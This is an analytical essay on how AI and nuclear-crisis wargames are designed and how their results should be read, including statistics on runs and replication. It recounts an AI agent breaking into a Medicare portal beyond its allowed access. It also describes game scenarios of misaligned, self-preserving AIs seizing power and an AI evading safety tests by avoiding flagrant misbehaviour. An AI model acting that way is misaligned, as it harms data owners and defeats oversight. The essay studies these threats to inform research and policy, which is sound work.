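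Separate roles also achieve little if one person can overrule the others. Van Riper was independent of the control group, but the exercise director still bypassed him. Downes-Martin recommends that the director have no career stake in the outcome, that the sponsor not control the game's funding, and that the director's superiors agree in advance to support her against interference. She should also have the sponsor sign a one- to three-page statement of objectives before she designs anything. If a superior still orders a change during play, she should explain the likely damage and record in the report who ordered the change.

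Two adjudicators could also judge the same moves without seeing each other's rulings. If one gives a cyberattack an 80% chance of success and the other gives it 20%, any conclusion that depends on the attack is weak, whatever the dice roll. Doing this for every move would badly slow a four-hour game. Organisers could instead send a second expert the five or six most important moves afterwards, with the original rulings removed. Agreement would be reassuring only if the two started with different views, since two people who both expect a fast takeoff may make the same mistake.

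Publishing each ruling with a one-sentence explanation would let outsiders look for patterns, such as corrections that always help one side. Hanson argues that overturning a result often does less harm than failing to record why it happened and what people could have learned from it. Goldblum and Reddie went further with SIGNAL, a game about nuclear weapons that they built with colleagues, by publishing the manual and an account of their design decisions so that other researchers could repeat or change the game. A company might have to keep details of its security secret, but it could still reveal who made the rulings and how often they were overturned. None of this helps if the organisers publish only the games they like.

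Organisers can also give an important role to someone who has no reason to please them. For a game in September 1942, after the defeat at Midway, the Japanese naval staff assigned the American side to intelligence officers who had recently returned from internment in the United States. According to Hanson, the staff kept these officers away from outside information until the game ended, so that nobody could influence them.

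The organisers of an AI game could also invite a critic to help design it. Someone who expects AI progress to be slow and easy to control could write a second set of rules for what AI systems can do, and adjudicate half the runs. If players still raced under the critic's rules, the racing would be less likely to be a result of the original designers' opinions. If they raced only under the original rules, the organisers would know which assumptions to examine. The critic would have biases too, but they would probably differ from the organisers', and readers could compare the two sets of results.

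## How scenario premises decide outcomes

Even an impartial adjudicator has to work from the scenario the designers wrote, and sometimes that scenario nearly determines how the game will end. For example, designers might assume that an AI wants power, will surpass humans at everything within six months, and has aims that no safety test can detect. If the AI then takes over the world, the players have mostly worked out what those assumptions imply. The game is hardly evidence that the assumptions are true, and someone who rejects one of them has little reason to change her mind about how likely a takeover is.

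### The premises that matter most

Takeoff speed determines how many chances players have to respond. If each turn represents three months, they have two turns to act when AI goes from human level to far beyond it in six months, and sixteen when it takes four years. Sixteen turns are enough for a government to pass a law, see it fail and pass a better one. Designers usually fix the pace before play. Adler's game took its pace from *AI 2027*, while *Intelligence Rising*'s designers deliberately set a faster pace than they expected in reality.

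The humans face an opponent other than each other only if the AI is misaligned. If the AI reliably does what its developers want, the main danger is what those developers, or a government that takes control of it, will ask it to do.

The size of the leader's advantage affects how long it can pause without losing its lead. A country two years ahead of its rival could stop for a year to test its systems and still be in front, but with a lead of only two months it would fall behind unless the rival stopped too.

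Outcomes also depend on what governments know. A president who is told that an AI has escaped will act differently from one whose advisers disagree about whether it has. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the players learn within a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents are behind the attack, but a real investigation could take months and still end in disagreement.

A scenario's starting point rules out anything people might have done earlier. The AI Futures Project's game usually opens after China has stolen an American AI, so no player can prevent that theft by improving security.

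Some premises are easier to overlook, such as the number of independent AIs. In one run of the AI Futures Project's game, all the copies of an AI in one company's data centres worked towards much the same goals. The five largest groups of AIs controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. A critic of this set-up expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, because each would take its goals mainly from its user's instructions. In that world, an AI trying to take over would face far more rivals.

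### Two games with different governments

Two runs of the AI Futures Project's game suggest that a premise about one government can strongly affect the outcome. In one, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than people who play these games expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the unusually worried and competent government, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The AI companies, the AI safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

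The humans' victory follows almost directly from its premise, since a pause is not very surprising when the government that leads the race wants one and is good at getting its way. The two results together are more interesting because they suggest that the same concern and skill achieve much more in Washington than in Beijing.

A participant in both runs attributed the difference to the two countries' bargaining positions. The United States had more computing power and international influence. If talks failed, it could carry on and probably win the race, at some risk that AI would take over. So China had good reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China could not persuade even an economic partner like Brazil to support its counterproposal, because other countries were afraid to oppose the United States.

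When China was the one seeking a pause, it had very little to bargain with. Even if it was ahead on safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about the risk of a takeover.

This argument is plausible, and people can examine it without trusting the players. But it depends on other premises, especially the American lead in computing power and American indifference to the risk. If China had had as many chips as the United States, or if American leaders had been even moderately worried, China might have had enough leverage to get a deal.

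The starting date also worked against China. The game it lost began about nine months before superintelligence, which left it little time to build alliances or catch up. Another participant thought China could have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier, and wanted to play the scenario again. If a bolder China would have won, the result depended more on how people played than on China's position.

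The AI's character may have mattered just as much. It was very persuasive, and it sought power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. An AI with other goals might have spared the world the consequences of China's weak position. With one run of each version, nobody can separate the effect of changing which government was worried from the effects of the players and the AI. A better comparison would keep the AI's goals and the starting date the same and use several groups of players for each version.

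### The dice roll for the AI's goals

In the AI Futures Project's game, the AI's goals are set by dice, which gave Adler a self-preserving AI and can produce aligned goals, misaligned goals or a mixture of the two. He and the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful AIs may or may not share human values.

Rolling dice to decide whether the AI is hostile stops organisers from making it hostile every time for the sake of a more exciting game. If the AI's player keeps the result secret, the other players have to make decisions without knowing whether they can trust the AI, as real governments would. But someone still has to decide what each roll means, and that choice can determine how often games end badly.

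As a hypothetical example, suppose disaster follows in 70% of games with a misaligned AI and 10% of games with an aligned one. If a six-sided die decides the AI's alignment and four faces make it misaligned, disaster will follow in 50% of games overall. If only one face does, the rate will be 20%, even though players behave the same way in each kind of game. An overall rate of disaster is therefore hard to interpret unless organisers also publish the odds of a misaligned AI. It would be more useful to report results separately for aligned and misaligned AIs, so that readers can apply their own odds.

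The dice also determine only part of the AI's character. Two players who both roll an AI that values its own survival may disagree about what that requires. One might cooperate until somebody tries to shut the AI down, while the other might try to seize power on the first turn so that nobody can ever do so.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers can easily change a premise and rerun a game between language models. These games are evidence about models rather than human leaders, as Panda and Reddie stress, but they show clearly how a scenario can affect the outcome.

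In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the disputed area. Seven months later, League and Dawson reported a game in which models used such weapons in only one of three versions.

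In that version, the researchers told one side to settle the border dispute on its own terms. In the other two, the models chose their own aims. They staged some nuclear demonstrations in the first of these and none in the second, even though one side in the second had gained new weapons that tilted the balance slightly in its favour. League and Dawson therefore suspect that a game's objectives cause the escalation.

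Payne's rules are consistent with that suspicion. On every turn, each side chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Threats to destroy the other side's cities gained less territory unless someone had already used a tactical nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numbers attached to the options, but they could see who was gaining territory.

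No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds this alarming, and it may be, but a side that conceded while its opponent held firm would have lost territory. To test whether the models are generally unwilling to concede, he could rerun the crises with rules that sometimes reward a concession, for instance by letting both sides gain from a ceasefire.

The briefings encouraged escalation too. In one scenario, Payne told the models that their opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that uses nuclear weapons after a briefing like that is partly doing what the scenario told it to do. Even so, Claude began one of these games by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, on the grounds that the intelligence might be wrong.

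Chance also produced some of the worst endings. Payne included accidents that could raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident raised it to the maximum. GPT-5.2's choices still contributed to those outcomes, because an accident could reach the maximum only from an action already close to it.

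In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the stories also differed. Those with deadlines included an imminent nuclear attack, a plot to overthrow the government and a winner-takes-all contest for rare minerals, while those without were about allies' confidence and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline from the story. He also mentions early rounds without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even when told that it had to strike first to survive. These rounds are better evidence for the deadline explanation because they posed a similar threat under different time pressure.

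*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes other simulations in which models usually kept nuclear use limited. These most often ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining, whereas every one of Payne's games had a winner. The difference is partly due to his rules, under which the side with more territory won if time ran out.

Premises do not explain every outcome, though. Payne ran one scenario, about whether allies would lose confidence in a country that backed down, with several pairs of models. Claude and Gemini played a 16-turn game that escalated to threats against cities. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Both games had the same rules and story, so the difference came from the models or from chance. Payne uses differences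 like this to argue that his Cold War setting did not dictate how the models behaved. It did not dictate everything, but a rule that rewards escalation could still push every model in the same direction by different amounts.

Panda and Reddie suggest that the cause lies in the models' training data. The data includes theories of coercion and deterrence, as well as governments' public statements, which exaggerate how willing leaders are to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on enemies believing the threat. It rarely includes records of the private meetings in which officials express doubts.

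This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's. An instruction to win may cause escalation because the model's training data contains so much about winning through threats, and a model with different training might pursue the same objective through talks. League and Dawson ran each version too few times to settle the question. Unlike Payne's models, theirs often had no set goal and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. A menu full of nuclear options might itself make nuclear use seem normal.

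League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model. Some runs would have a set goal and others would not, and some runs in each group would use a menu. Comparing the runs would show how much the goal and the menu each affect that model. To test the training explanation, researchers would also need models trained on different text.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models in a game about the sovereignty of Greenland. The rate of escalation rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the researchers framed the situation around coercion, and it rose for all eight models. This is good evidence that framing affects models from different developers, though they may have responded alike partly because they learned from similar text.

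Comparing a model's launch rates across prompt languages can be informative even when the scenario is heavily biased. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* uses a scenario designed so that launching nuclear weapons is the best move, because only the model's side has them and using them eliminates the opponent. The launch rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is reckless. But the paper varies only the language of the prompt, so the incentive to launch is the same in English and Japanese and cannot explain a difference between them.

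### Starting in the middle of a crisis

RAND's Robot Insurgency opens with the cyberattack already under way, so its runs are not evidence that one is likely. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control over AI because the harm could be very large, though they accept that it is unclear how this would happen. They set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and told participants to assume that politics, technology and security weaknesses would be much as they are today.

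Some conclusions depend on details that the designers could easily have written differently. The rogue AI agents in the second turn did not communicate, and participants said they needed to understand such an AI's motives and how to talk to it. If the agents had sent a list of demands, participants might have worried less about what the AI wanted and more about whether it would keep a promise.

The designers left the attacker's identity open in the first turn, so the finding that the right response depends on who launched the attack relies less on a single premise. Participants considered China, a rogue AI and terrorists, and thought a terrorist attack might require a broad coalition that included China. The finding still assumes that the attack is large.

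Smith and colleagues start their exercise so late because they expect American policy on advanced AI to develop mainly in response to crises. They think AI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with them all in advance. If they are right, it makes sense to practise the response. But if governments can prevent most such crises, an exercise that starts after prevention has failed could draw attention to emergency powers and away from cheaper preventive measures. Some of RAND's groups did work backwards to discuss prevention, but they could not play out an earlier decision to see what it changed.

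### From a conditional result to a forecast

To turn what happens under a premise into a forecast, a reader has to supply the probability of the premise. Suppose that disaster follows in 80% of games with a fast takeoff and 10% of games with a slow one. The numbers are again invented. A reader who thinks there is an 80% chance of a fast takeoff should put the chance of disaster at

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66.

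A reader who gives a fast takeoff only a 20% chance should put it at

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

The two readers accept the same results but disagree about whether disaster is likely, because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Settling that requires evidence other than more games, such as measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research.

The proportion of all games that end in disaster cannot replace this calculation, because that proportion depends on how many fast and slow games the organiser chooses to run. If she ran nine fast games for every slow one, 73% of all her games would end in disaster.

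When an outcome depends on several premises, their combined probability is harder to calculate because they may not be independent. A fast takeoff leaves less time to test an AI, so it may also make undetected misalignment more likely. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25% when they are independent and 50% when they always occur together. Readers also need to know exactly what the designers meant by "fast". If takeoff took either three months or five years in the games, a reader who expects it to take 14 months has to guess what would happen in between.

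### When a conditional result is enough

Planners often want to know what would happen under a premise, regardless of how likely it is. An official writing an emergency plan for an AI-enabled cyberattack needs to know which decisions would cause trouble if one happened. Robot Insurgency can reasonably assume an attack, just as a fire drill assumes a fire, as long as its conclusions are about the response.

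That defence works only if organisers state the premise along with the result. If takeoff lasted six months in every game, an accurate summary would be "Governments lost control of AI in nine of ten games with a six-month takeoff". Leaving out the takeoff length makes the result sound like a warning about governments.

Organisers also have to vary the premise to find out whether it mattered. Governments might have lost control just as often with a four-year takeoff, for instance because the players for Washington and Beijing never trusted each other. A planner could then worry less about predicting the speed of AI progress and more about trust. If governments lost control in only one of ten games with the slower takeoff, gaining time would look much more valuable.

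Organisers can't test every combination of premises this way, because five premises with two settings each produce 32 scenarios, and a four-hour game for a dozen busy people is hard to arrange even once. They could concentrate on premises that informed people disagree about and that seem likely to change the ending. The AI Futures Project's two games suggest that the leading country's attitude to risk is a good candidate.

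Language models could help organisers choose which premises to vary. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article by a wargaming practitioner, describes running a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions, opposing moves and dice rolls before any human plays it. If endings change sharply when the leader's advantage falls from twelve months to three, organisers should run human games with both values.

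The organisers would first have to check that the models were responding to the shorter lead and not to its wording. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds framing sentences, such as one that describes a threat as existential, to otherwise identical scenarios, and the organisers could do the same. If a sentence like that changes the endings as much as nine months of lead time does, they should not use the models' results to decide which leads to test with people.

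## AI futures that are hard to play out at a table

Organisers can vary a game's premises, but only among futures that people can play out in a game. A few people can spend an afternoon playing a president and advisers responding to a missile launch, but they would struggle to play out how the car changed American cities, because that took decades and involved millions of people who were only deciding where to live or how to get to work.

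The AI games described so far need a handful of actors, decisions that other players can respond to, a sequence of turns, and an ending within a few hours. A dispute over chip exports fits this format easily. Other AI futures lack one or more of these features and have to be altered to fit.

### Events too fast to discuss

Each turn of Adler's game covers a few months. Suppose that during one turn, AI agents attack a power grid and the grid's own AI agents respond, all within ten minutes. The players cannot take part and the adjudicator has to tell them how it ended, so the run provides no evidence about the exchange itself.

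In reality, people would have little part in those ten minutes either. Their important decision would come earlier, when they chose how much the defending software could do without asking anyone, and players can make that decision at a table. But the game doesn't capture how automated systems trigger one another. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack for anyone to notice and correct an error. Jackson expects AI agents to cause such accidents because they can behave unpredictably and act very fast.

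If organisers pause the attack halfway so that players can discuss it, the players may shut down the right computers in time, and human control will look easier than it is. The Naval War College's games had a similar flaw because players had far longer to think than a captain in a night battle. A one-minute limit on decisions would help with a crisis that lasts an hour but not with one that lasts a second. For a crisis that short, engineers could simulate the automated systems separately and give players the result.

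### Millions of AIs with different instructions

The critic who expected thousands or millions of separate AIs in the AI Futures Project's game thought training mainly limits how an AI pursues the goals in its instructions. On this view, two copies of the same model could have opposing goals, just as two lawyers from the same law school can represent opposing sides.

People involved in the game replied that it allowed for many AIs, but that computing power was very unevenly distributed. The copies in one company's data centres, which shared essentially the same instructions, made up 20% of all AIs at first and just over half at one point. It therefore seemed reasonable to them to play one to four large factions and treat the rest as minor AIs that could cause trouble or raise the alarm but had little power. In one phase, the public also had access to the most advanced AIs, which barely affected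 the outcome but might have mattered if development had paused.

Treating many AIs as a few factions is fair for questions about strength, such as who would win a struggle over the largest data centres. It works less well for rare accidents, which depend on how many AIs there are and not just on how much power each has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of a million AIs has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a given month. They would cause about ten accidents a month on average, but a player who treats them as four factions might not cause any. Organisers could add accidents at a fixed rate, but that rate would be another assumption.

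A game with four factions also leaves out what happens when many weak AIs do the same thing at once, such as moving their users' savings out of the same bank.

### Markets, voters and small companies

Human depositors can cause a bank run too, because each fears that the others will withdraw their money first. If one person plays all the depositors, that fear disappears and the player decides whether a run happens, so the game cannot help anyone find out what would start one.

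Voters are hard to represent for the same reason. In the AI Futures Project's game, a single role covers the press and the public. A real president who shut down AI might please most of the country but infuriate the one state that will decide the next election, whereas a single player will tend to react in only one way. Whoever plays the president can also win that player over in a five-minute conversation. Start-ups often have no player, which is partly why *Intelligence Rising* did not reflect their importance.

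RAND has tried to bring in more of these groups. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26 games about an economic crisis and about business and civil society. In nearly every game, participants from government, business and civil society warned that artificial general intelligence could displace entire categories of workers very quickly. It is useful to know that such different people share this concern, but the games already assumed profound economic disruption. They are also weak evidence about what the displaced workers would do, because even a union official who can explain what her members want may not know whether they would strike.

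*Planning for more than one future*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, describes a workshop on two possible versions of 2030. About a third of the participants came from industry, including leading AI companies, and most of the others came from unions or civil society. Such a group can expose disagreements that would not come up among people role-playing a cabinet. But a discussion that starts in 2030 skips the choices that led there, which may be the ones people most need to understand.

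Some useful actions are also too dull for a crisis game. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, suggest that small companies keep a list of where they use AI and make a named executive responsible for it. They also want insurers and large customers to reward developers for managing risks well. No player limited to two policy actions would use one on such a list, even if it would prevent more harm than an emergency summit. Cibralic and colleagues combined five tabletop exercises with interviews and a review of earlier research, which is a better way to find measures like these than play alone.

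### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without an AI ever seizing power. Existing trends and incentives could slowly reduce human influence over the systems that society depends on, even if no single advance in AI were transformative. A bank might let AI approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes, and a ministry might let it draft regulations because it is faster. Each choice could be sensible on its own, yet people could end up with little say over lending or regulation.

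Suppose that each year organisations hand AI 5% of the decisions people still make. After one year, people would make 95% of the decisions they make now, which would hardly be a crisis. After 14 years, they would make fewer than half.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says this kind of risk is hard to model because no single agent causes it and no single event defines it. The paper draws a flowchart of one possible path, in which AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, displaces people from jobs that pay a living wage, and eventually leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. This path is hard to turn into a game because players need a reason to act on each turn, and it can unfold without a villain or a decisive meeting.

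Designers could compress 14 years into seven turns and show the players a score for human influence. But players who watch the score fall from 95 to 49 in one afternoon will probably try to stop it. In reality, there may be no agreed score, and many of the people in charge at the end would not have been there at the start. If the designers hide the score, players may not notice the decline, but they may have nothing to do.

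*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A backlash from voters or a wave of strikes might stop that progress. Fixing the rate of progress in a game's rules would build in the disputed assumption. Otherwise, the outcome would depend on whoever plays the voters.

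### What players cannot imagine or will not accept

A person playing a superhuman AI cannot think of superhuman plans, and the other players cannot introduce inventions they are unable to imagine. A technology tree contains only advances that its designers have thought of. Free-form rules let a player announce a new invention, but the player still has to know what it does.

Designers can partly avoid this by specifying an invention's effects without explaining how it works. In one run of the AI Futures Project's game, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then mattered even more, because a month of its chip production was now larger relative to the computing power that remained. A participant pointed out that a far more efficient kind of AI that needed a new type of chip could have a similar effect without missiles. Organisers could introduce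 that invention without anyone knowing how to build it. However, this method works only for effects that somebody has thought of.

Players can also reject a future they understand. In *Intelligence Rising*, they resisted the idea of one company gaining overwhelming wealth. If players consistently avoid that outcome, it will rarely occur in games, however likely it is in reality.

Their resistance may still be informative. A player who expects the government to tax or break up the company has named a mechanism that experts can examine, while one who says only that such wealth is absurd may be unable to imagine it. Facilitators could ask players for their reasons and then require the group to play on with the rich company in place. The game would then take the company's wealth as given, but players would at least have to deal with its consequences.

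### The months before anyone knows

Games about AI crises usually begin once there is a crisis to discuss, but in June 2026 an AI agent caused an incident that the government concerned did not hear about for almost three months.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the Australian government released. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data, though OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

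| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
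| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It sent its warning at 2.42am to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next day during a routine check. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

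An exercise that opened with a meeting of the prime minister's advisers would start on about day 92. It could still raise real problems, such as government staff's worry that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. But until then, the important decisions were up to people who rarely have a role in crisis games, such as the engineers who decided how to monitor the agent and the staff who checked the inbox.

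Starting the exercise late also affects which remedies players are likely to suggest. Advisers might ask for a faster way to convene ministers, but that would not have helped during the first 83 days. A strict reporting deadline could have cut most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email. During the first 54 days, the company needed better internal monitoring.

The breach caused no obvious damage, which is one reason it could go unnoticed for so long. The deadly attack in Smith and colleagues' exercise, Robot Insurgency, would be on the news within minutes. But the rogue agents might have spent months before the attack spreading through other people's computers, when they would probably have been easier to stop.

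Organisers cannot easily add this quiet period to a game, because players expecting an AI crisis will treat any strange email as the first clue. A drill at a real agency would avoid this problem. With permission from the agency's head, organisers could send a realistic test report to its public inbox on an ordinary day and measure how long it takes to reach the minister's office.

### Longer games, models and written scenarios

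Linked games can recover some of the time that a single session leaves out. Organisers could hold one session a week for six weeks, each continuing from the last. Between sessions, players could consult lawyers, draft a bill or plan in secret. There is a precedent for such a large commitment, since RAND ran a month-long game in the 1950s. New players could also take over halfway through and inherit commitments they never made, as a new government does. That would be a better test of whether anyone notices a gradual loss of influence. It would still leave out the millions of people making small choices, and real officials would find six afternoons even harder to spare than one.

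Computer models are better suited than tabletop exercises to representing large numbers of people. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy from 2026 to 2030 in which AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the economy grows by 15% a year.

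The path of AI progress is an assumption in the model, much like a scenario premise in a game, and the model calculates what follows from it. It cannot generate a new kind of protest or an unexpected alliance between unions and banks, as players might. Organisers could combine the model with a game by letting players set policy and having the model calculate growth and unemployment after each turn. Players who refuse to believe in extreme wealth might also take it more seriously if they can see which assumptions produce it.

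A written scenario can cover any length of time and any number of actors. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040 and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A four-hour game could not follow all of that in much detail. But in a written scenario the authors decide how every government and company responds, so nobody with opposing interests tries to wreck the plan. Larsen and colleagues drew partly on tabletop exercises, which can supply some of that opposition before the writing starts.

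Writing also makes it easier to add up the effects of many small events. Jackson describes four futures between extreme abundance and catastrophe, in which AI accidents cancel out different amounts of the technology's benefits. Each accident might cost millions or billions of dollars without being a national catastrophe. Few organisers would gather a dozen officials to discuss any one of them, but together they could cost more than the single disaster that officials usually rehearse.

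### Which futures get played

Sudden, visible crises are easier to play than some other futures, so a collection of AI games will contain too many of them. According to Predd and colleagues, each exercise in the "Day After AGI" series presents an "acute crisis" for American security or the economy. Girven at one point counted 52 runs across nine crisis scenarios. *Intelligence Rising* and the AI Futures Project's game cover longer periods, but both give leading roles to the American and Chinese governments, which makes conflict between states easy to play. RAND's economic games are a partial exception, since much of the trouble in them occurs within a country.

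Suppose that 50 sudden crises and 50 gradual changes deserve equal attention. If designers can make workable games out of 40 of the crises but only five of the gradual changes, 89% of the games will be about crises, and running every game a hundred times would not change that proportion. Someone who reads all the after-action reports might conclude that sudden crises are the main danger, when the reports mostly reflect what a dozen people can play in an afternoon.

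The same bias can affect policy. Players who face an attack have little reason to ask for unemployment insurance that can cope with mass layoffs, or for someone to check how many decisions a ministry has handed over to AI. A government could reduce the bias by listing the futures it worries about before choosing how to study them, then using games only for those that depend on how a few people respond to each other.

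## Number of runs, replication and experimental design

Even when a future is suited to gaming, two groups can play it out very differently. CSIS, a Washington think tank, played 24 runs of a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In one run, the player for China tried to defend the Chinese coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the whole invasion fleet in a single turn. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) point out in *The First Battle of the Next War* that anyone who had seen only that run would have drawn a badly wrong conclusion, because other Chinese strategies did much better. Yet Goldblum and Reddie say that organisers generally run traditional wargames only once.

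### Why the run is the unit of evidence

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times with up to sixteen players each time, so more than 60 people could have taken part. But the players in a run all hear the same arguments, so their views are not independent evidence. If one former general convinces the table that China launched the attack, a dozen people may end up wanting to confront China, and their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

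Like players, moves within a game are not independent, because each one responds to earlier moves. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) reports preliminary results from the nuclear game SIGNAL. Games that started peacefully tended to stay peaceful, and games that started with nuclear use tended to have more of it. Ten nuclear strikes in one run may therefore all follow from a single decision in the first round.

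Organisers can get separate evidence from each player by asking everyone to write down a decision before anyone speaks. But this only surveys individuals, and the group might decide differently after talking.

### What four or forty runs can establish

An outcome's true rate is the share of games in which it would appear if organisers ran the same game with new groups forever. If the true rate were 47%, the outcome would appear in four runs out of four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). With any lower rate, four out of four would be even less likely. By the usual 95% standard, an outcome that appears in all four runs could therefore have a true rate as low as 47%. The same reasoning gives the other limits below.

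| Independent runs | Lowest plausible rate if it always appeared | Highest plausible rate if it never appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 24 | 88% | 12% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |
| 43 | 93% | 7% |

The AI Futures Project has run its game more than 30 times and reports that cyberattacks always feature. If the runs were independent, cyberattacks would occur in at least 90% of such games, so the number of runs is not the main weakness in a forecast based on them. But an AI takeover that never happened in 43 games could still happen in 7% of such games, which is too often to ignore.

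These limits apply to an outcome named before play. Analysts more often look through their notes afterwards for whatever recurred. If 50 issues could come up in an exercise, each with an even chance of coming up in any run, about three will come up in all four runs by luck. A report on those three would make them look almost inevitable, although each arises only half the time.

This problem only slightly weakens the conclusion Smith and colleagues drew from Robot Insurgency about the need to trace an attack quickly. Readers can see for themselves that confronting China conflicts with asking for its help, so the conclusion depends less on how many groups noticed the conflict.

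### Runs that share a facilitator

The table also assumes that the runs are independent, but three facilitators led all 43 of the *Intelligence Rising* games in the 2024 paper. If one of them tends to rule that advanced AI is unsafe, his games will resemble one another more than they resemble the others'. Statisticians call this clustering, and they measure the loss of information with the design effect:

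design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of games per facilitator and r is the correlation between games with the same facilitator. r would be 0 if the facilitator made no difference and 1 if all of one person's games ended identically. Nobody has published r for *Intelligence Rising*, so this example assumes that it is 0.2 and that each facilitator led a third of the 43 games, or about 14.3. The design effect is then 1 + 13.3 × 0.2, or about 3.7. Dividing 43 by 3.7 gives about 12, so the 43 games would contain roughly as much information as 12 independent ones.

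No team in those games delayed its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. With 43 independent games, the true rate of such delays could be as high as 7%, but with 12 it could be as high as about 22%. The number of independent games these are equivalent to depends heavily on the assumed correlation. It would be about 26 at a correlation of 0.05 and fewer than six at 0.5.

Extra games led by the same people add very little information. If the results of games led by the same facilitator have a correlation of 0.2, even thousands of games run by three facilitators would provide less information than 15 independent games. If ten facilitators had shared the original 43 games, those games would have provided as much information as about 26 independent ones. Recruiting new facilitators would therefore make results firmer than scheduling more sessions with the same ones.

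### A crisis game with 115 teams

More runs make it easier to say how often something happens in a game, but finding out why takes a controlled experiment. The International Crisis Wargame is one of the best examples. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) describes its design, and *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by the same researchers, reports its results. The game had 580 players in 115 teams, at places that included universities, a national laboratory and the US Naval War College. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear power whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region.

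The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit let the team hack into the neighbour's nuclear command system and prevent a launch. A vulnerability meant that the neighbour could do the same to them. Each team wrote a plan for a mild crisis, choosing from a list of 16 actions. Some teams then did the same for a severe crisis.

No team used nuclear weapons in the mild crisis. In the severe one, the results depended on the exploit:

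| What the team had | Teams that used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Exploit only | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

The game is evidence against many scholars' expectation that the vulnerability would be the greater danger. They had reasoned that a government that fears losing control of its weapons might use them first. If nearly all 115 teams played the severe crisis, in four groups of about the same size, roughly nine teams with the exploit used nuclear weapons and no team without it did. Chance alone would then produce a split that uneven only about three times in a thousand. The difference between 21% and 11%, however, is about three teams and could easily be luck.

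Vulnerable teams found other ways to take risks, which a count of nuclear strikes alone would have missed. Some gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, and some automated the launch, so that hacking the command system would not disarm them.

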